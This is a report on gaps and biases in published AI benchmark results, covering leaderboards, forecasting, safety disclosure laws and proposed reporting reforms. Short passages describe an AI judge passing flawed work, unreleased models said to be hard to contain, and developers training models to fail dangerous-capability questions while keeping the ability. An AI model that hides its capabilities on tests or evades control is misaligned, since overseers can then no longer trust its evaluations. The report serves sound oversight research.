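A grader that accepts bad work has the same effect. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the AI's work and a human professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned its pass mark on four older models until it passed about 3% of their work, as the humans had. When they tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where humans had accepted 8.33%.

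One project shows how an AI judge can be fooled. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge would notice this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current AI models are still weak at operating the software needed to do that. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help compare models, but it would badly mislead anyone who wants to know when AI reached a particular score.

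Luck can also push the best of many scores too high, as on Chatbot Arena. Suppose ten equally good models each have a 20% chance of completing any given project. On 240 projects, their scores would typically differ from 20% by about 2.6 points, and the best of the ten would average about 24%. Luck raises scores on the Remote Labor Index leaderboard a little more, since Scale Labs tested agents in two environments and lists each agent's best performance. For an agent with a true completion rate of 2% in both environments, taking the better result adds about half a point on average.

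### False plateaus and false jumps

A chart of the best published score stays flat until someone publishes a better one, so a flat stretch may hide real progress if nobody is testing new models. Suppose the best available model improves by three points a month, from 5% in January to 38% in December, but testers publish results only in those two months. The chart will stay at 5% through November, making it look as if AI has stalled, and then jump 33 points in December, as if it has suddenly taken off.

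The Remote Labor Index is prone to this because human experts grade every project, and Scale Labs acknowledges that the time and expense make it difficult to test new agents often. Until July 2026 the best published score was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Then results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out together, and the best score rose to 15.8%. GPT-5.5 had been available since at least early May and Fable 5 since June, so the leaderboard still showed 4.17% while customers were using a model that could score almost four times as high.

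The harness also changed with that update, and the older models kept their scores from earlier set-ups. Some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% probably came from larger budgets and better tools, but nobody can say how much without rerunning Opus 4.6. The doubling of the score from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence of progress between models because both ran in the new harness, although Fable 5 had three times the budget.

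Written descriptions of scores can also become outdated. Epoch AI's page on the Remote Labor Index describes current scores as "in the low single-digit percentages", which was true when the benchmark came out.

Plotting each score at the model's release date, instead of the date someone published the result, can avoid most of this. The flat line should stop at the last date on which someone had tested the leading models, and the chart should be blank after that.

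### When did AI reach 20% on the Remote Labor Index?

Missing scores also make it harder to tell when AI reached a milestone. One example is the date when a publicly available model could first complete 20% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The table combines the two official leaderboards with Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2.

| When the score was public | Scores |
|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83%; ChatGPT agent and Gemini 3 Pro 1.25%; GPT-5 1.67%; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 (default) 2.08%; Manus 1.0, Manus 1.5 and GPT-5.2 (medium) 2.50%; Manus 1.6 Max 2.92%; Claude Opus 4.5 3.75%; Claude Opus 4.6 4.17% |
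| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 6.25%; Claude Opus 4.8 8.33%; Claude Fable 5 15.8% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 17.92%; GPT-6 Astra 20.83%; Claude Opus 5.5 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 41.3% |

According to Scale Labs' page, official scores use only the 230 private projects. But the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so 20% presumably means 48 projects. Astra completed 50 and Opus 5.5 completed 51.

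A model could score above 20% by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI launched Astra that day, and Astra's score shows what it could do from launch, provided the testers used the released version. Opus 5.5 doesn't change this limit because it came out on 22 September, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Scale Labs doesn't date its entries for either model. Anthropic repeats both scores in its table for Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so someone who relied on that table alone would date the milestone to November.

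The earliest possible date is harder to establish. A low score rules out an earlier date only if testers had tried the strongest models available at the time. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which suggests that models up to its release in June were still below 20%. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and neither has a score in the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) rates Opus 5 at 63, Fable 5 at 62 and Sol at 61 on its general index of model ability, so either of the July models might have reached 20% on freelance work.

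The later leaderboard narrows this a little. Its third-placed model, Fable 5.1, has 17.9%, so if Opus 5 or Sol was on it, neither scored higher than that. If nobody had tested them, AI could have reached 20% in July. Google's models are an even larger gap, because the newest one in the table is Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's table has no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. The public record best supports a date between July and 3 September 2026, assuming that no untested model reached 20% earlier.

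Even the low score for Fable 5 was uncertain at first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives it as 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects, so Fable 5 had completed 35. If it had failed all of the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, and if it had completed them all, 23.8%. Fable 5 could therefore already have passed 20% when the first figure was published, but the leaderboards' later figure of 15.8% rules that out, at least for that harness.

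Chance matters too, because Astra and Opus 5.5 passed 20% by only two or three projects. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error around Astra's score is about 5 points for predicting how it would do on similar freelance work. The margin for repeating the same 240 projects would be smaller, since some are easy or hard for every model. Fable 5.2 is the first model clearly above 20% by either margin, so a cautious analyst could still defend 9 November as the latest date.

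Drawing a line between two distant scores is a poor substitute for collecting the ones in between. A straight line from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 passes 20% in April. That is almost certainly too early, because Fable 5, released in June, still scored below 20%. A line on the logit scale passes 20% in July, which is closer, but knowing that requires the intermediate scores.

### Costa's audit of the public record

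Forecasts of AI progress often need two kinds of measurement on the same model, such as its benchmark score and the computing power its developer used to train it. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public record couldn't support the forecast. He instead published *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of that record with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

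Costa selected 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights. For each, he looked for an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. He found both figures for only seven systems.

| | Training compute and time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
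| Closed systems (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open systems (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The gaps differ between open and closed models. Developers of open models tend to disclose how they trained them, while none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate. METR's current series of time horizons covers only closed models. Comparing only similar models can't correct for this, because no open model in the sample has a time horizon. METR tested some open models, including Kimi K2, with an earlier version of its method, so their absence from the current series doesn't prove that METR ignores open models.

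Seven systems are too few to show whether more compute, better algorithms or a different way of testing caused the improvement. The seven points also cluster in time and come from a few developers, though a line through them may look smooth.

Costa also compared METR's time horizon before and after its 2026 revision, using the seven systems with results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rise about 1.2 times as fast as the old ones. If the horizon doubled every six months on the old version, it would double about every five months on the new one. Joining the two series would therefore make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

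Other benchmarks have similar breaks. The best score on the public problems of SWE-bench Pro was 80.3% when OpenAI rejected the benchmark in July. Scale Labs now lists Opus 5 at 99.4% on a second version. Treating the two scores as one series would show a rise of 19 points, some of which may come from the changed tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's score on Artificial Analysis's index as 64.9, but by September it was 62. Fable 5.1's score of 66 is a gain of 4 points over the September figure but only about 1 over the older one. Testers can make scores comparable across versions by running a few older models on each new version.

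METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73.2%. Because these results share tasks and methods, an error in METR's approach could affect all 52. Costa calculates that the record is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it.

That percentage depends on how Costa counted. For each of 26 systems, he records two time horizons, one at 50% success and one at 80%, which makes 52. If these are the 52 results, each system counts twice. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a majority.

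The percentages also depend on the choice of systems. One author chose them, partly because they had the records he needed for his original forecast, and he lists four known systems that he left out. He warns that the figures describe his record, not all frontier models. A different selection could easily have yielded more than seven systems with both measurements, or a smaller share for METR. The split between open and closed models is more likely to appear in another sample, because it follows from what developers disclose and whose models METR tests.

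Time horizons can't fill the gaps on other benchmarks either. They are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that models did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can't do some music transcription that a professional can do quickly, but they can finish digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a longer time horizon how many more freelance projects a model could complete.

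### How far open models are behind

Missing scores also affect estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones. The usual method is to pick a score on a benchmark, find the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, and count the months between their releases. OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open model R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched it on several benchmarks, which gives a lag of 4.3 months.

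The lag between closed and open models can be measured by when each first reached a given score, but only if somebody tested the first models to reach it. Suppose a closed model reaches 50% in January and an open model released in May would also reach it, but nobody tests the open one. If the next open model to be tested reaches 50% in September, the lag appears to be eight months instead of four. If the May model is tested but the January one isn't, and the next closed model reaches 50% in March, the lag appears to be only two months. Testers generally cover closed models more thoroughly, so missing scores probably make open models look further behind more often than they make them look closer.

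Even where both open and closed models have scores, the choice of benchmarks can make open models look nearly caught up or far behind. Across 17 benchmarks with fairly good coverage, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public tasks and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The shorter lag may be misleading because developers of open models may be training on public tasks, deliberately or not. The longer lag may be exaggerated because people who run private tests often avoid the developer's own servers to keep the tasks secret, and some of the other companies that host open models serve them badly.

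On some tests, nobody can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. There are no open-weight models in the Remote Labor Index table or the time horizons in Costa's sample, two of the best-known measures of how well AI does long, practical work. Closed models passed 20% on the Remote Labor Index by early September, but an open model with no score might be two months or two years behind them.

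Researchers can measure the lag between closed and open models only once an open model has reached the chosen score. Even with a complete set of scores, they can therefore work out how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models, but not how long open models will take to match today's closed ones.

### Forecasting questions that depend on a score

Forecasting questions often use benchmark results as criteria so that everyone can agree on the answer. For example, the criteria for a question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus include a result on APPS, a set of programming problems. A model may be able to meet such a criterion long before anyone runs the test. Until someone does, the people managing the question can't resolve it with the specified evidence, so they have to wait, accept a substitute or guess.

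The Remote Labor Index scores show how easily details can decide the answer to a question about AI progress. If the question were whether any model would score at least 16% by the end of July 2026, the answer would be yes based on Fable 5's first published score of 16.1%, but no based on its later score of 15.8%. If the question were whether any model would reach 20% by the end of September, the answer would depend on whether someone had saved a copy of the leaderboard, because Astra and Opus 5.5 were both available by then but their entries have no dates. It would also depend on whether the question was about the models' ability or the publication of a score.

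Forecasters have to allow for unreported scores. The chance that a qualifying score appears by the deadline is the chance that a model can achieve it multiplied by the chance that, if so, someone tests the model and publishes the result in time. If a forecaster puts the first at 80% and the second at 60%, the forecast should be 48%. A reader who sees only the 48% may conclude that the forecaster doubts a model can achieve the score, when half or more of the doubt may be about whether the result will be published in time.

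Question writers can reduce the problem by naming who must run the test, which harness and version count, and what happens if nobody runs it. They should also specify whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the score's publication. Costa recommends that any dated forecast state the exact benchmark version, the model and its test conditions, and the evidence that links past scores to the target. Readers could then at least see how much of the forecast depends on scores that don't exist yet.

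### Models that outsiders cannot test

The best published score is also a lower bound on what existing models can achieve, because companies have models they haven't released. Outsiders can't test these models, so public score matrices have no rows for them. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

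OpenAI abandoned the rollout of at least one planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The public series goes from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a chart will show the progress between them as a single step.

Even released models exist for some time before they come out. METR and another outside evaluator tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Artificial Analysis did the same with Fable 5.1. So 3 September is the date by which a public model had reached 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and some company probably had a model that could do it earlier.

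The delay between finishing a model and releasing it distorts the measured rate of progress only if the delay changes. If companies always release models three months after finishing them, public scores are three months out of date but rise as fast as internal ones. If the delay grows by one month every four months, public scores will rise only three quarters as fast as internal ones, and outsiders will see a slowdown that isn't happening inside the companies. Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, its public scores could stop rising while its models continued to improve.

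## Unreported safety results and rules for disclosure

Some benchmarks measure abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A missing score on one of these tests should be interpreted differently from a missing score on a coding or mathematics test. Several governments now have rules about what developers must disclose.

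### Why silence reads differently on tests of danger

When a developer hides a coding result, the score is probably low, but on a test of dangerous capability the unwelcome result is a high score, because it can delay or stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The index doesn't tie that order to any benchmark score, but the case shows that officials can suspend a model they think is dangerous, even after its release.

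A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities also advertises a capable model, so not every developer wants to hide it. Anthropic, for example, published Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results itself. On tests of safeguards, as on most benchmarks, a developer may prefer to leave out a low score, which here means that the model seldom refuses harmful requests.

Even a published score is weaker evidence of safety than of ability. A score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, which is enough to prove that the model has an ability. To show that a model is safe, a developer needs evidence of the most that anyone could get out of it. Poor prompting, too few attempts and active safeguards all lower the score and make the model look safer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards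 switched on. Those results are weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

A missing result gives no reassurance at all. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model could seriously help a would-be bioweapon maker at 5%, and a good test would catch 80% of such models without false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%:

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

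If nobody publishes a result, the chance stays at 5%, or rises if the developer normally reports that test. The developer may have run the test and passed, but outsiders can't take an unpublished pass into account.

A detailed account of where a model succeeds might help an attacker choose what to ask it, or draw attention to a promising method. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Security is therefore a legitimate reason to withhold details. But if a developer withholds only its alarming results, readers will learn to infer that a withheld result is alarming. To avoid this, the developer has to withhold the same details whatever the outcome.

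### Three safety reports against the STREAM checklist

STREAM is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test works and is graded, how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities (elicitation), the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the developer's interpretation of the results. At most 23 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion that applies by fully describing a bad test.

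In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test independently, and all three then settled disagreements. Only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

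At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, and eight in full. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, but eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

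The companies left out different things even when they ran versions of the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its result, but it left out human experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether its level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version.

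The o3 report shows how omitting results from a harder form of a test can hide an increase in capability. OpenAI gave the virology test in a form where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have concluded that nothing had changed. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must identify every correct answer. When it later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form may have been close to its ceiling for these models. This was not concealment, because OpenAI stated which form it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

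No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question with an answer, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one such test as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for turning a biological agent into a weapon. Reed and colleagues could not tell from this description whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning, and a high score would mean something very different in each case.

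All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good practice, and the companies had published before the checklist existed. Three reports from 2025 also can't show how developers report today, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed. The larger limitation is that none of the 28 criteria requires a list of every test the developer ran, so a company could run ten biological tests, document the three most reassuring ones thoroughly and get an excellent grade.

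### What the transparency indices count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, compares which capability and safety results developers report for seven models. Its capability table covers nine benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, and shows reported results in 36 of 63 cells. Its table for safety and "responsible AI" also covers nine benchmarks, but shows reported results in only five of 63 cells. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of these benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to attempts to get around safeguards.

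Developers do more testing than those five ticks show. Stanford HAI notes that they also run internal tests but seldom disclose them in a standard form that outsiders can compare. The count also depends on which benchmarks are listed. The nine on the list mix tests of danger with tests of bias and factual accuracy, and include none of SecureBio's biology tests. One of the nine is WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons. Google included it in its report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the later Gemini 3 has no tick for it. Google may have stopped running it, stopped reporting it, or published the result in a document that Stanford HAI didn't count.

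Independent testers don't fill many of these gaps. Stanford HAI finds that public evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis focus overwhelmingly on reasoning, coding, mathematics and images. It attributes this partly to difficulty, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. That explanation is weaker for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because they apply to most models in much the same way.

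The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their data, models and customers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of about 41 out of 100 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several old ones stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Stricter criteria can't easily explain the whole fall, because companies' scores dropped by such different amounts. Amazon lost two points and Anthropic five, but Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had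 stopped disclosing information it used to share.

The index has separate indicators for whether a company publishes test results and whether anyone could reproduce them. Companies tend to publish results without enough detail to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Readers can use the combined scores to see which kinds of information are scarce, but not to determine whether a particular company is hiding a particular result.

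The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. On risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also criticises xAI for having no data on whether its models can do AI research.

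A low grade can mean that a company does poor safety work or that it discloses little about its work. The institute acknowledges that it finds these hard to tell apart, since it relies mainly on public information. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. DeepSeek, for example, could have run a good set of biological tests in private and still received an F. The F would then be an unfair measure of how carefully DeepSeek behaves, but a reasonable measure of how much public evidence there is that its models are safe.

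### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no rule in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to publish its results on a named benchmark or to publish a complete list of the tests it ran.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest, but most of the disclosure it requires is not public. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should evaluate them for four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on these evaluations and their results, normally before the model's release. For each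 relevant evaluation, the report should include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

The public gets much less information. Under the code, developers publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, which a developer can do without naming any tests.

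California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company chooses which assessments to run. It can redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

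SB 53 also requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that named its tests in the framework would be legally required to run them. Few companies are likely to name their tests, since a vaguer framework leaves them more freedom.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, but not to publish those records. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

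| Rule | What officials receive | What the public receives | Must the developer publish results on named tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (in use) | A detailed report on the evaluations, with sample outputs | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Incident reports and summaries of risks from models in internal use | The safety framework and summaries of risk assessments and their results | No |
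| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | No |

A developer can therefore comply fully with the rules in all three places and still have an empty entry in a public table. Lawmakers have good reason to leave test names out of statutes, since a recommended benchmark can prove faulty within months, as SWE-bench Pro did, and legislatures seldom amend laws that fast. But lawmakers haven't yet required developers to list the tests they ran, which they could do without deciding which tests developers should run.

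### What happened to antidepressant trials

Medicine has dealt with unreported results for longer than AI has. A drug company that wants approval in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not they appear in a journal. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to identify results that are missing from the journals.

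*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA files with journal publications for 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 registered trials with 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
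| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the complete set, the drugs did work better than placebo, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, but the average in the published trials was 0.41, about a third higher.

Almost all the missing trials had disappointing results, so in this case failure to publish did indicate a bad result. But journal readers could not have known that 23 trials were missing. Turner and colleagues could count them only because the companies had registered the trials before anyone knew the results.

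The table also shows the limits of counting missing results. Eleven trials were published in articles that gave a more favourable impression than the FDA's analysis, for instance by emphasising a different outcome from the one originally planned. An AI developer can similarly make a model look better by changing the harness, the number of attempts or the scoring after seeing the results, and a list of benchmark names would not reveal the change.

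Reporting later improved. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. In the meantime, leading medical journals had begun to refuse unregistered trials, and Congress had required companies to post many results publicly. These rules probably helped, but comparing two periods can't prove it, since attitudes to hidden trials had also changed.

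Disclosure rules achieve less when they are not enforced. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were legally due to report results. Only 41% had posted them within the one-year deadline, and 64% had posted them by the time of the study. Registration let the researchers identify the 36% that had not posted results and who had run them, but nobody can produce such a figure for AI benchmarks.

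### A list fixed before testing

The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of benchmarks that a developer files before it tests the final version of a model. A missing score for a listed benchmark would then be hard to explain innocently unless the developer gave a reason, because readers would know it had planned the test. They could infer very little from a missing score for an unlisted benchmark. The economic argument about disclosure assumes that readers know a result should exist, which is usually untrue in AI but would be true for the listed benchmarks.

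The list would also have to fix the model version, harness, number of attempts and scoring rule, so that the company couldn't quietly change them. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it should state which results would change the company's view of the risk. Reed and colleagues found nothing that specific in the three reports they studied, although OpenAI uses indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues don't think these thresholds need to bind the company, which may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

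AI developers could get around such a list of benchmarks more easily than drug companies can. A large drug trial takes years, and the company can't cheaply run it beforehand to see the result. An AI developer can test a nearly finished model overnight, see that it does badly on a benchmark, and leave that benchmark off the list. It would help to require developers to file the list earlier and to include every benchmark they used on the model during development. An outside body could also add a few tests after the developer had filed.

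Some institution would have to withhold something from developers that didn't take part, as the medical journals withheld publication. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it already receives detailed reports and could ask for the list at the start. Large customers could also require the list before they buy.

### A reason for every blank

The easiest of these reforms is to state why a score is missing, since the developer usually knows. Anthropic already explained two gaps in its Mythos Preview report. A short list of standard reasons would make such explanations searchable.

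| Stated reason | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|
| Not run | The developer has no result to hide; the ability is untested |
| Run, but invalid | A result exists; the reader can ask what went wrong and whether anyone will repeat the test |
| Run, but withheld for security | The result may be alarming unless the developer always withholds this test; an outside body should confirm that it has seen it |
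| Replaced by another test | The successor's score is the one to look at |
| Not applicable | The model lacks the necessary input or output, such as images |

A developer could lie about why a result is missing, and "not run" would be the most tempting lie because outsiders can rarely disprove it. But lying is riskier than silence, because employees can expose a false statement and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The same legal risk may persuade a company's lawyers to say nothing, so developers will probably volunteer reasons most often when the explanation is harmless. A rule requiring a reason for every missing result would remove the option of saying nothing.

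### Shared records of results

Published scores often lack the details needed to compare them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on simpler question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment.

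One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some choices were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its harness because it tested models with a plain prompt, but another auditor might have marked that item as not applicable. The averages are therefore rough, but finding that eight papers report no cost figures didn't require fine judgment.

Every Eval Ever, the collection by Batzner and colleagues, tries to fix this with a standard record. Each record states who ran the test, whether they built the model, how they got access to it, which settings they used and how to read the score. It can also link to the model's individual answers. Unknown settings are marked as unknown, not filled in with defaults. Nobody can edit a record once it is accepted. Errors are handled by a visible correction or retraction, so a change like OpenAI's quiet edits to its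 GPT-6 Astra launch post would leave a trace.

People often leave fields blank even when there is a standard form. Batzner and colleagues found that the service or company running the model was unknown or missing in 98% of rows. When they gave each of the collection's source formats equal weight, an average of only 27% of rows recorded this information, and 23% recorded the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Many of the results came from old papers and leaderboards that never published those details. Records of new results could be more complete if testing software filled in the form automatically, and the project already has converters for three widely used testing programs.

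The records also describe only tests that someone ran and reported, so a missing record is still ambiguous. A small extension would help by allowing a record for a planned test to hold one of the standard reasons in place of a score. Combined with a list fixed in advance, this would let a program find every unexplained blank.

### Independent runs, and who pays for them

Outsiders can only verify a developer's account by running some of the tests themselves. Governments already pay for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report was the institute's first public analysis of the trends and came after two years of testing. Officials can therefore know things about a model long before the public does. This serves national security, but other researchers still lack the results.

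The main objection to running every test independently is the high cost of agent tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests, repeated attempts or human graders. That is little for a government or a large AI company, but far too much for most university groups.

An independent tester could check a random sample of benchmarks instead of all of them. Suppose a developer has run 50 benchmarks and hidden ten of the results. If the tester picks ten of the 50 at random, there is a 92% chance of including at least one hidden result. This would take a fifth of the work of checking all 50, and the developer could not know in advance which results would come out. Random selection also gives a fair estimate of how the missing scores compare with the published ones.

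Whoever pays for an evaluation should not be able to choose the tests or stop publication. An industry levy paid to a public institute would meet this condition better than a contract between a developer and its evaluator. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, because a test is less independent than it looks when the evaluator depends on the company.

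### Leaked questions, security and teaching to the list

Benchmark developers worry that more disclosure will leak their questions into training data. This objection applies only to publishing example questions, because a score or an explanation for a missing score reveals none. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example carries much less risk than a whole test. The example could also be a question that is no longer scored. Independent runs are a greater risk, because the questions pass through the model developer's servers. Testers need an agreement that the model developer will not keep the questions. Disputes over such terms can leave more scores missing, as ARC Prize's refusal to run Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's terms shows.

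Security is a stronger objection for biology and hacking tests. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive words from an example, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication. They also suggest giving the full details of elicitation methods, which might help attackers or competitors, to an outside body that can confirm the developer followed good practice. This works only if the outside body has enough access, time and expertise to disagree. It would also need to state which tests it saw, whether the list was complete and whether the results support the developer's conclusion, since a one-line statement that it had "reviewed" the tests would add little.

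The hardest objection to answer is that developers will train their models for whatever tests are on a fixed list. This inflates scores on capability tests. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could teach the model to refuse or fail those particular questions without removing the underlying ability, which would make the model look safer than it is. If the list stayed the same for years, many of its tests would also become saturated, as Cybench has.

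Setting the list of required tests separately for each release would keep it from becoming outdated. Developers could replace an outdated test as long as they said so before testing and ran both versions on at least one model. It is harder to prevent developers from training for the listed tests. Private questions help, as do extra tests that an independent body chooses after training has finished, but a developer can still train on similar material. However, companies already train for popular benchmarks, and they currently have no obligation to report the ones where that training didn't work.
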